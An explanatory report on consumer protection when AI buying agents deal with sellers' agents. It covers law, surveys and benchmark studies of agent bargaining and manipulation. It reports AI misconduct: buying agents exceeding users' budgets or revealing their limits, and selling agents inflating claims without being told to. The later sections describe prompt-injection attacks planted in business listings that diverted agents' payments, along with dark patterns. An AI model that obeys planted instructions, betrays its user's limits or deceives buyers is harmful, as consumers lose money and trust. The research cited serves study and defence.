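# Consumer Protection When AI Agents Buy from Sellers' AI Agents

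## What happens when a buying agent meets a selling agent?

Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which AI agents do some or all of the steps. A buying agent is AI software that searches, chooses, bargains or pays for a consumer. A selling agent presents products, sets prices, negotiates or makes sales for a business. Both can do more than earlier shopping software. A price-comparison site, for example, lists offers for a person to choose from, whereas a buying agent can choose an offer and pay for it.

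*Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, an article in The Regulatory Review by law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, points out that rules on false advertising and mandatory disclosure assume a human is weighing up the purchase. If an AI agent makes a bad purchase instead, somebody still has to bear the loss. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Busch (2026) found little specific guidance in EU consumer law on how to divide that loss among the consumer, the agent's supplier and the trader.

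### One purchase, from instruction to delivery

Suppose a consumer tells her agent to buy a quiet dishwasher for at most $600. That instruction is the agent's mandate. The agent provider is the company whose app she uses and whose terms she accepted. It may have built the underlying AI model itself, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, or it may rent one from a separate model developer with whom she has no contract.

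The agent then searches for sellers, either by clicking through shops' websites much as she would or by exchanging data directly with their systems through a shared standard such as the Agentic Commerce Protocol or the Universal Commerce Protocol. Either way, it reaches a seller and perhaps the seller's own agent, which answers questions about noise and may have some authority to negotiate the price. A shop that lacks the skills to build such an agent will get one from a supplier. A false answer about decibels could therefore come from the shop's product data, the supplier's software or the underlying model.

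Payment brings in two more parties, the bank that issued her card and the card network (such as Visa or Mastercard), which connects her bank to the seller's and writes the rules for disputes. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes one example of how an agent pays through this system, using ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, which creates a record of what she allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

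After that, the purchase proceeds like an ordinary one. The seller delivers the dishwasher and handles returns and customer service. If the machine is defective, she still has whatever protection her card provides, which can include a chargeback (a reversal of the payment under the card network's dispute rules).

### Whose agent it is, and who approves

Where a buying agent operates affects whose interests it is likely to serve. A marketplace can build one into its own shop, as Amazon did with "Buy For Me". The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes how this system sends the customer's payment and address details to outside merchants so that she can buy their goods without leaving Amazon. Busch worries that a marketplace's agent will favour the marketplace's own products. An independent agent shops across many sites that its provider does not own, which makes it harder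 to tell which business is liable for a mistake. Busch is most concerned about an agent built into the operating system of a phone or computer, because it could become the main or even the only way the device's owner buys anything.

Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can search Amazon's store and place orders for its user, arguing that the agent had entered without authorisation while disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) follows the case. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the agent, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court vacated the order on 4 August 2026. The court reasoned that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because Comet acts only when its user tells it to. The court refused a rehearing in September, and the underlying case continues. The ruling concerns access to a website. It leaves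 open whether similar reasoning would make users responsible for whatever the agent buys there, which could leave consumers worse off.

The other distinction is between a purchase that the consumer confirms and one that the agent completes alone, within limits she set. Many providers still ask for confirmation, and they have a legal reason to. Under the model statute on electronic transactions that nearly every US state has adopted, a person may be able to get out of a deal made through an automated system that gave her no chance to prevent or correct an error. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that a provider cannot override this rule in its terms of service, so a confirmation prompt protects the provider and the merchant as well as the buyer.

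### Three ways for the dishwasher to go wrong

In case A, a selling agent misleads the buying agent into buying a $580 machine that is not quiet. The price is under the limit and the payment looks normal. The consumer discovers the problem when she switches the machine on.

In case B, sellers' agents hold the price at $560, when it would be $480 under competition. The buyer gets a quiet dishwasher within her budget, but she overpays by $80 and will probably never find out.

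In case C, the agent pays $720, which is $120 over the ceiling. According to Busch, this kind of overspending can result from a technical malfunction, a hallucination (something the model made up and presents as fact), or a prompt injection (text that the model treats as an instruction even though it didn't come from the user). Even if the machine is worth $720, the user never agreed to spend that much.

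An approval screen like the one in ChatGPT Wallet helps her a good deal in case C, because it shows the total. It helps much less in the other two cases. She cannot tell from a list of items and a price whether the seller's noise figure is true, or what the machine would cost if the sellers were competing. She also sees less of the market than she would have seen by shopping herself. Manchon compares this with a page of search results, where a shopper can at least scroll past the sponsored listings. An agent returns a short list with a sentence of explanation, so she cannot see which products it dropped or whether a seller paid for its place in the ranking.

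Four bodies of law bear on these cases:

- Contract and agency law determine whether the agent's deal binds her, which depends on attribution (the rule that treats an automated system's action as a particular person's) and on authority, the power to bind someone else.
- Payment law determines whether she authorised the payment, and so whether she or a payment provider carries most of the loss.
- Consumer law forbids traders to deceive or manipulate consumers and gives buyers rights such as withdrawal from an online contract.
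- Competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices, and has far more trouble with tacit collusion, in which prices stay high through mutual adaptation without any agreement.

Case A belongs mainly to consumer law, case B to competition law, and case C to contract, agency and payment law, but a case can involve more than one area. When a dishwasher is bought on a false description, for example, the contract itself may not stand, and the buyer may get her money back faster through a card dispute than through a claim for deception. Regulators have begun to explain how existing rules apply to software. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance in March 2026 under which consumer law covers an AI agent's conduct just as it covers a human's. That helps when a selling agent lies to a person, but less clearly when it lies to another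 machine. In the EU, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act in November 2026, but it is not yet law.

### What was in use by late 2026

Many consumers already use AI for shopping advice. Busch cites a McKinsey survey from March 2026 in which 46% of EU consumers used AI tools to discover products and 63% used them to compare offers or learn about features. Letting AI make the purchase is much rarer. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) concluded that most consumer-facing AI had so far helped users decide but left them to act.

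OpenAI's progress has been uneven. It launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025, quickly moved away from it, and had released a redesigned product-comparison service by March 2026, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). In June, Visa announced that it had embedded its payment network in ChatGPT. Visa's earlier attempts had worked only with a single retailer or a small set of enrolled merchants, but Fortune (2026) reported that this one could potentially reach any merchant that takes Visa. Under the plan described in Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, while Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. Purchases without a manual checkout would come "eventually".

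The Wallet that followed in November is more cautious. It requires a security check for every purchase, and it began with US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro who are at least 18 and hold an eligible US-issued card, a small share of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects people to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, product category or period. Until then, case C should be rare among Wallet users who read the screen before approving a purchase.

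Many businesses do not want AI agents as customers. United Airlines said in the week of the launch that it would block agents from booking tickets. Amazon stops them from buying on its platform despite its setback in the Ninth Circuit, and the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking them. OpenAI warned that some sites may block agents by accident and that fraud-detection systems may flag and decline legitimate agent purchases.

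Selling agents arrived in ChatGPT in the same week as the Wallet. *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026) describes Business Agents, which eligible US online retailers and service firms can set up to answer customers' questions using their product details. OpenAI requires these agents to disclose that they are AI, keep prices accurate and avoid pressure tactics, and a purchase needs the user's explicit approval. For now, buyers complete the purchase on the brand's own website. A business can also pay for an advertisement that leads to its agent, though OpenAI says this does not change how often ChatGPT recommends the business.

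With both products running, OpenAI can be the consumer's agent provider, the model developer, the supplier of the seller's agent and the seller's advertising platform for the same dishwasher purchase. The two launches do not by themselves connect a buying agent with a selling agent, because a Business Agent chats with a person and a Wallet purchase goes through a merchant's existing payment system. The Future of Privacy Forum describes dealings between agents for opposing parties as "edging closer to reality", which seems about right.

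### How many people would let an agent pay

Surveys differ widely on whether consumers would accept AI making purchases for them. In August, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported a poll by the marketing agency Croud in which 69% of Americans said they would let AI buy something for them without their approving the individual transaction. In November, the identity-verification company Signicat published a European survey in which 69% were uncomfortable with AI making purchases on their behalf (Gibson, 2026, *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf*).

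Some of that gap may come from surveying people on different sides of the Atlantic, but more of it probably comes from the questions. Croud's figure counts anyone who would let AI buy something without their approval, however trivial, while Signicat asked how comfortable people were with the practice in general. When Signicat asked about amounts, 19% said they would trust AI with a small purchase and 8% with an expensive one. Both companies have an interest in their results, and Signicat surveyed only adults who had applied for a financial product in the past year, 4,050 of them in nine countries, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *歐洲最新調查* (2026).

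*Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Accenture, separated the degrees of delegation more carefully and used a far larger sample of 25,590 people in 16 countries. It reports that 74% would have an agent carry out specific tasks such as reordering or returning goods, 32% would let it choose a product within set boundaries and then approve the payment themselves, and only 9% would let it complete purchases alone. Acceptance of full autonomy was highest, at 12.5%, for recurring services such as insurance and utilities. Gartner (2026) found similar results in a much smaller sample of 322 US consumers, where willingness to let AI make the purchase decision peaked at 11%, for low-stakes goods such as household supplies.

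Surveys that ask about general comfort or likelihood find Americans divided. The fraud-prevention firm SEON found that 68% of 2,026 US adults use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task, but half were uncomfortable with one using their card, even for a purchase they had requested (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, 42% were very or somewhat likely to let AI buy for them.

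All of these answers are to hypothetical questions, and people are least willing to delegate expensive, infrequent purchases such as a $600 dishwasher. Some people are more willing to delegate if they can return the item. Among US millennials in a survey covered by Retail Dive, 42% would let an agent buy within a $250 budget if they had seven days to return the item, compared with about a third without that safeguard.

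Consumers are cautious about agentic commerce, but forecasts of the market's size are high. Busch cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that agents will handle between 10% and 20% of e-commerce transactions in 2030. McKinsey forecasts $3 trillion to $5 trillion of transactions worldwide by the same year, but it counts everything that agentic commerce could "orchestrate", which could include sales that a person still approves.

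## How often do buying agents overpay or break their budget?

When nobody is trying to trick them, recent AI models rarely agree to a price above their user's limit. They lose the user's money in less visible ways, by telling the seller the limit, settling too early, or bargaining less well than the seller's model. A $600 limit on a dishwasher doesn't prevent any of these mistakes, because an agent can make them and still pay $599.

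### Going over the limit

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate with each other over the prices of real products. They collected actual retail prices for 100 cars, electronic devices and homes, and used 50 of these products in the experiment. Wholesale prices are often not public, so GPT-4o estimated one for each product. The researchers gave both agents the retail price but gave only the seller the wholesale price. They told the buyer to get the lowest price it could and refuse anything over budget, and the seller to get the highest price it could and refuse anything below cost. Each of nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family played both roles against every model, including itself. A negotiation could last up to 30 rounds, and after each one GPT-4o extracted the latest price from the messages and assessed whether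 the buyer had accepted it.

Zhu and colleagues set five buyer budgets for each product. For a dishwasher that retails at $700 and costs the shop $500, the budgets would be $840 (120% of retail), $700 (retail), $600 (halfway between retail and cost), $500 (cost) and $400 (80% of cost). The researchers calculated the share of all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, that closed above the buyer's budget and the share that closed below the seller's cost.

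| Model | Deals over the buyer's budget | Deals below the seller's cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No buyer went over budget at the two most generous levels, but those levels are a weak test of whether buyers respect their limits. Sellers usually start near the retail price, so a buyer with $700 or $840 can accept almost any offer without overspending. With a $400 budget, every possible deal breaks at least one limit, because the shop may not sell below $500 (a price of $450 breaks both limits). The only correct move is to walk away. Zhu and colleagues chose this level to see whether agents would refuse, and the weaker ones often kept negotiating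 until they reached a deal. Since all the overspending happened at the three lower budgets, Qwen2.5-7B must have gone over budget in nearly 20% of negotiations there.

Newer and stronger models have almost stopped breaking their price limits. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, bargain as buyers and sellers against a scripted counterpart. In a third of each model's 1,800 negotiations, no price was within both sides' limits. The counterpart never broke its own limit, so any deal in these cases meant the model had broken its limit. Twelve of the 13 models never made such a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one in 0.17% of cases.

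Small models that anyone can download and run are less dependable. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 such open-weight models as negotiators of refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a simulated person. They agreed to terms worse than the person's limit in 1% to 26% of episodes, though only two very small Qwen models exceeded 6%. A limit that changes partway through is harder to keep. In 30% of the situations, the simulated person tightened the limit after the negotiation had begun, and 13% of the resulting agreements met only the old limit. A consumer who lowers her agent's budget during a negotiation takes a similar risk.

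Software outside the model can catch most unauthorised agreements. When Liu added a check on steps that would commit the buyer, one model made almost no unauthorised agreements.

### Paying too much within the budget

A buyer with $840 can pay $750 for the $700 dishwasher without exceeding its budget. Zhu and colleagues measured such overpayment separately, as the share of completed purchases that closed above the retail price. It occurred mostly at the highest budget. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided overpaying, while the other four models sometimes overpaid.

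In the conversations, the seller often asked early on for the buyer's budget, and the buyer answered. The seller then moved its price toward that figure, even past the retail price, and the buyer accepted without objecting. Zhu and colleagues say the buyers were told not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but the full prompt in the paper's appendix contains no such instruction, so it's unclear how much of this disclosure was disobedience.

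Agents with larger budgets also got smaller discounts on average, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest figures. Some of that gap arises because a buyer with $500 can't close a deal at $700, however badly it bargains. But Zhu and colleagues also saw buyers with generous budgets accept the first price below their limit instead of pushing for a better one. A consumer who sets a high ceiling to be safe may therefore lead her agent to settle for a higher price than it could have negotiated.

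Some buyers had the opposite problem and kept negotiating without result. Zhu and colleagues call a negotiation deadlocked if it reaches round 30 with neither a deal nor a refusal. Deadlock was most common among weaker buyers with low budgets, which kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price. This problem has largely gone away. Apart from the older GPT-4o-mini, every model in TERMS-Bench closed at least 93% of the deals that were possible. Some delay remains. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of models agreed 99.4% of the time when the seller moved first, but they took an average of 2.99 rounds where ideal bargainers would need 1.50. The extra rounds hardly matter to someone buying a dishwasher, though they do matter to a factory waiting for parts.

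Agents still reveal their clients' limits. Liu's models disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, and 16 of the 17 disclosed it more often than they broke it. In one episode, an agent seeking a credit from an internet provider asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless she got at least $145, and she got $145. The pressure and planted instructions that some counterparties used explain little of the disclosure. Averaged over the models, the disclosure rate under each tactic was within 3 percentage points of the rate with a cooperative counterparty.

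Liu tried remedies on only one model. Giving the agent a checklist of its duties made no significant difference to how often it represented its user faithfully. The software check that stopped unauthorised agreements had no effect on disclosure because it didn't examine the messages. Liu tested models of up to 120 billion parameters with step-by-step reasoning off or set low, so the large commercial models may disclose less.

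### What a leaked $600 limit costs

Suppose the consumer will pay up to $600 for the dishwasher and the shop will accept anything from $500. Economists call these two figures reservation prices, and the $100 between them is the surplus that the two sides divide by bargaining. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the buyer's share of it as

(buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

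At a price of $550, her share is (600 − 550) ÷ (600 − 500), or one half.

Suppose her agent writes that it can't go above $600. A seller that believes this has no reason to charge less. It can ask for $600 and wait, because buying at that price is no worse for her than going without. Her share falls to zero, and she pays $50 more than she would have otherwise. The agent has stayed within its mandate, and the receipt doesn't show that she overpaid.

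Liu measured this effect by replaying the same negotiations with and without one sentence that revealed the buyer's limit. Without the sentence, a simple rule-following agent won 0.70 of the available surplus, which would mean a price of $530 for the dishwasher. With it, the agent won nothing, so the price would be $600. Two small language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, had less to lose because they were worse at bargaining. In negotiations where they reached a deal both with and without the sentence and had not already revealed the limit themselves, the sentence lowered their share by 0.30 to 0.32 of the surplus, or about $30 on the dishwasher.

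These are worst cases, because Liu programmed the counterparty to offer exactly the disclosed figure and hold to it. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. For example, in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which Claude models traded employees' belongings, an agent looking for a bicycle said in its first post that it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked for only about $75, and they settled on $65.

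Sellers have a reason to want agents that bargain harder. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes training an AI seller to haggle with three buyers at once, each with a hidden budget. In one sample conversation, the seller picks the buyer with the highest opening bid and holds out for the full list price.

### Working out a budget that nobody stated

A buying agent's offers can reveal its budget even if it never states the figure. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of an agent negotiating a health insurance premium with a private budget of $3,000. The agent makes large concessions at first, then smaller ones, then almost none as it nears $3,000. An insurer that sees only the offers can roughly estimate the budget from this pattern. The paper proposes adding randomness to the offers so that buyers with similar budgets look alike.

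*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) studied how a buying agent can reveal what a consumer would pay, even without having a budget or making a series of offers. The agent shopped for wireless headphones with a selling agent that had five models in stock, from $49.99 to $399.99. In half of the 720 conversations, the buying agent had a strictly confidential budget between $50 and $500. In the other half, it had no figure, only a description of the consumer, such as a graduate student on a very tight budget (representing $50) or a serious audiophile (representing $500). After at most four turns, a separate agent read the conversation and estimated the most the consumer would pay. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, played every role.

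The confidential budgets stayed fairly well hidden. The estimate rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar in the real budget, so the average estimate was $111 for buyers with $50 and $222 for buyers with $500. With the descriptions, the estimate rose by a full dollar for each extra dollar, averaging $88 for the student and $510 for the audiophile.

Alavi and Nozari call the cause role coherence, meaning that an agent representing a particular kind of person shops the way that person would. The student's agent asks whether better noise cancellation is worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asks about lossless sound and doesn't object to the price. This breaks no instruction, since the consumer described herself so that the agent would shop to suit her. When Alavi and Nozari removed all financial language from the descriptions, the estimates still rose by 85 cents per dollar. When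 they deleted every mention of the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the finished conversations, the figure was 93 cents. Telling the agent to be discreet is therefore unlikely to help. They suggest changing what reaches the seller instead, for example by having an intermediary turn the description into a generic query, though this would make the agent somewhat less able to tailor its search.

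The near-perfect match is limited evidence because Alavi and Nozari decided what each imaginary consumer would pay. It shows that the model's idea of an audiophile agrees with theirs. Real audiophiles vary, and a different model might guess differently. The accuracy in dollars also depended on the prices mentioned in the conversation. When Alavi and Nozari removed these, the estimate for the audiophile rose to $1,390, although all six consumers stayed in the right order. A seller could use the order alone to offer smaller discounts to people who seem willing to pay more, though no seller in the experiment did so.

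Keeping the budget confidential was also easier in this test than it would be in many shops, because the selling agent was instructed not to ask about money unless the buyer raised it. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the selling agents did ask, and many of the buying agents answered.

### When the seller has the better model

A consumer may get a worse deal because her agent runs on a weaker model. Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as their strong model and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing of models had completed. When GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models bought from DeepSeek-R1, the buyer paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when buying from itself. When the weak model was the seller, it received 7% to 14% less. The average deal was worth about $1.4 million because the products included homes, so these percentages are weak evidence about appliances. If the 2% figure did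 apply, the buyer of a $600 dishwasher would pay $12 more.

The selling model affected the discount more than the buying model did. With a GPT-3.5 seller, discounts differed by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buying models. With a GPT-3.5 buyer, the discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the selling model. If that holds in real shops, a consumer gains less by upgrading her agent than a shop gains by upgrading its own.

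The gaps persist in models newer than those from 2025. Among the TERMS-Bench models that closed at least 97% of possible deals, the share of the surplus won ranged from 0.52 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of $17 on the $100 at stake in the dishwasher example. GPT-4o-mini won 0.19, less than a fixed rule that moved 1% of the remaining distance toward its limit with each offer. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with price histories for 831 Amazon products and got a similar ranking. They also found that models conceded too much when the counterpart's tone was warm, so a buyer may pay more when the selling agent is friendly.

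Anthropic tested the same thing with real goods. It gave each of 69 employees $100 and had Claude interview them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded on the company's Slack for a week without checking back with them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. In the one copy whose deals were honored, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

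For the same item, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, and an Opus seller got $2.68 more. The average price was about $20, so the buyer's saving was roughly 12%, compared with 2% in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The difference may be larger here because second-hand goods have no retail price to keep the two sides' offers close together. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

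People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results, a split that could be chance. With so few people and losses of a few dollars, the survey could easily have missed some dissatisfaction. Participants also gave their ratings before any goods changed hands, and the goods they received all came from an Opus-only market. Still, they saw the results of all four markets side by side, which should have made differences easier to notice than they are for a shopper, who normally sees one price from one agent.

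Telling an agent to bargain hard did not make up for a weaker model. In Anthropic's trial, buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less, and aggressive sellers earned no significant premium once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which employees in six offices exchanged books through their agents, again found that the model affected bargaining results more than the instructions did. Practice may not help much either. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 recent models run online shops for a simulated year, and 16 showed no clear sign of getting lower prices when they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier.

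An agent can also get a good price on something its user doesn't want. In the book exchange, each participant ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat the agent put a pair of books in the same order as its user 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents' limited knowledge of people's tastes held the market back more than their trading did. In the earlier trial, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

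## How can a selling agent manipulate a buying agent?

A seller can influence which product a buying agent picks before the two sides start negotiating. The mildest methods are those shops already use lawfully on people, such as paying for a good spot on the page, and the most hostile is prompt injection. Between these are descriptions written to suit a particular model, false claims, persuasion in conversation, and dark patterns, which are designs that steer someone into a choice they would not otherwise make. Some methods require control of the page, which belongs to the shop or marketplace, but a selling agent can use others just by exchanging messages.

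### Position and badges

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop whose pages showed eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. In every version they shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash looked at a screenshot and chose one product for a typical shopper.

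All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. A product that Claude chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Strong position effects remained when the agents read a plain ranked list with no images, so the cause isn't purely visual. Models seem to treat order as a sign of quality, or to stop weighing options once they have a good one. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a bias that consumers have learned to allow for can suddenly change.

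To compare a badge with a price change, Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard choice model. Each product gets a score, and the chance that the agent picks it is e^score divided by the sum of e^score for all eight products. A badge adds a fixed amount b to the score, while raising the price by a fraction g subtracts p × ln(1 + g). The two cancel when

g = e^(b ÷ p) − 1.

For Claude, the "Overall Pick" badge had b = 1.060 and p = 1.623, which means the badge would offset a 92% price increase. On this estimate, a dishwasher would sell as well at $576 with the badge as at $300 without it. The equivalent increase was 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini. Such large increases are probably an extrapolation, since the experiment kept its price changes small enough not to transform the market. The evidence for the badge's effect at an unchanged price is stronger. The badge raised a product's chance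 of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini.

A "Sponsored" label cut the same 10% chance to about 8% or 9%. Paying for placement can still be worthwhile, because the money also buys a better position. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) moved one inferior product in a simulated general store to a sponsored slot near the top of the search results. Agents bought it in none of 60 runs before the move and in 48 of 60 afterwards. They had already opened its page in 45 of the 60 runs before the move, so the slot changed how they judged the product as well as whether they saw it.

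### Descriptions written for a model

A seller can also find out what a buying model responds to and tailor product descriptions to it. Allouah and colleagues recorded what each model bought in 200 trials, then gave a selling agent the page, one product's features and every product's market share. The selling agent rewrote only that product's description and was told not to invent features. The rewrite made no significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product category and buying model. In the rest the gains were large. For example, a mousepad gained 21.8 percentage points of market share when GPT-4.1 was the buyer. The average gain was 2.7 points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

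Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more a seller can charge a model by adding one sentence to a product's description. They showed the model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. For headphones, GPT-4o reached that point at a price 19.8% higher when the sentence was a recommendation from audio experts, and 21.4% higher when it was a claim to be the top seller with over 100,000 customers. The increase was only 0.7% for calling the product a popular choice and 1.6% for a warning of low stock. If the expert figure held for dishwashers, a shop could charge $599 for a machine identical to a $500 one, stay within the agent's $600 limit, and still win half the sales.

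Giving weight to an expert recommendation is sensible if the recommendation is real, and GPT-4o gave more weight to relevant experts. For a coffee machine, praise from experts in the right field raised the price it would accept by 21.6%, compared with only 1.9% for praise from audio experts. Other wording effects are harder to defend. GPT-4o accepted a 22.3% higher price for a product described as kept by nine out of ten buyers than for one described as returned by one in ten, although both descriptions give the same fact.

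The effects vary considerably between models. The contrast between keeping and returning had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B, while a low-stock warning made Claude Sonnet less likely to choose the product, which it picked in only 19% of trials at equal prices. GPT-4o and most of the other models tested were already old, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

### False claims and fake reviews

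A selling agent can exaggerate without being told to. In *Toolflation* (2026), selling agents rewrote the descriptions of software tools in a simulated online store. They were told only to compete, but with every selling model, their claims grew beyond what the tools could deliver. With one model, the claims exceeded the sellers' own evidence by so much that the buying agents resorted to choosing by position in the list. Exaggeration works because a buying agent often has little information except the seller's text. A shop that means to be honest could therefore still have an agent that gives a false noise figure for a dishwasher.

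*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sellers' lies sway buying agents. In this simulated market, built at Microsoft, buying agents looked for restaurants or contractors that met customers' specific requests, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating. Agents for the businesses answered questions and made offers. Some businesses advertised invented awards or reviews, or spread false health scares about rivals. Buying agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost unaffected, and those running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the lies. Those running GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more payments to the dishonest businesses.

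These lies were fairly easy to ignore, because an award doesn't show whether a restaurant serves the dish the customer wants. A false decibel figure is more dangerous to someone who asked for a quiet dishwasher, because it bears directly on her request.

### Persuasion in conversation

For the stronger models in Bansal and colleagues' market, answering first helped a seller far more than lying did. Buying agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13%.

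The order of the search results, by contrast, made little difference to these models. A fast seller exploits their habit of taking the first acceptable offer without waiting for others. Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly every lie but accepted the first offer every time in some tests, so a model that is hard to deceive may still be bad at comparing offers.

Giving the agents more options made their choices worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers got 4.3% less value with GPT-4o and 65.4% less with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that when agents contact more unsuitable businesses, they receive more poor offers early on.

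There is less evidence about persuasive talk. Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment with 126,000 conversations in which classic techniques, such as appeals to authority and scarcity, raised three leading models' compliance with requests from 35% to 51%. The requests tested safety rules and did not involve shopping, but the results suggest that models have picked up some human responses to pressure, probably from the human writing they learned from. A selling agent could also fit its pitch to the customer, since Alavi and Nozari found that the way an agent shops reveals roughly what its user would pay.

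### Dark patterns

Dark patterns manipulate an agent through the design of the page. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 600 constructed tasks and 100 taken from real websites. In one kind of task, the agent buys flowers on a page where premium shipping is already ticked. Every trick was avoidable, and without the tricks the agents completed at least 98.7% of the constructed tasks. The tricks worked on the agents in 60% to 79% of the constructed tasks and 55% to 71% of the real ones.

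The agents' written reasoning showed three common mistakes. Sometimes an agent never noticed what the page had added to its basket. Sometimes it believed the page's claims, as when one agent chose an air fryer because the shop had marked it down to $882.90, although the alternative cost the same. Sometimes it recognised the trick but still made the wrong choice. For example, one agent identified a double negative about data sharing as deceptive and worked out what it meant, but then clicked the wrong answer.

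Hiding costs can mislead a buying agent that tends to decide before it has all the facts. Li and colleagues set up search results that showed the price of a product's basic version but gave the price of the version the user needed only on the product page. GPT-5.6-Terra, a 2026 model running with little reasoning, bought that product in 35 of 60 runs, although a better one was available.

### Prompt injection

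A language model reads its user's instructions and the text of web pages together, and it can mistake text on a page for an instruction. Bansal and colleagues planted false instructions in the descriptions of some businesses. A basic version told buying agents to choose that business, and a stronger one added a made-up emergency involving its rivals. When GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B was the buyer, the attacks often diverted every payment to the attacker. Sonnet 4.5 resisted both versions and GPT-4.1 mostly did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger one.

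Busch warns that, beyond causing a bad purchase, an injection could make an agent transfer money or leak its user's data. He adds that attackers can also use images, because changes too small for a person to notice can alter what a model recognises in them.

Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which specially written web pages led commercial search assistants to promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. As more sellers used such pages, the assistants recommended all of the products less often, so sellers as a group may gain nothing from these attacks.

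### Do agents resist tricks aimed at people?

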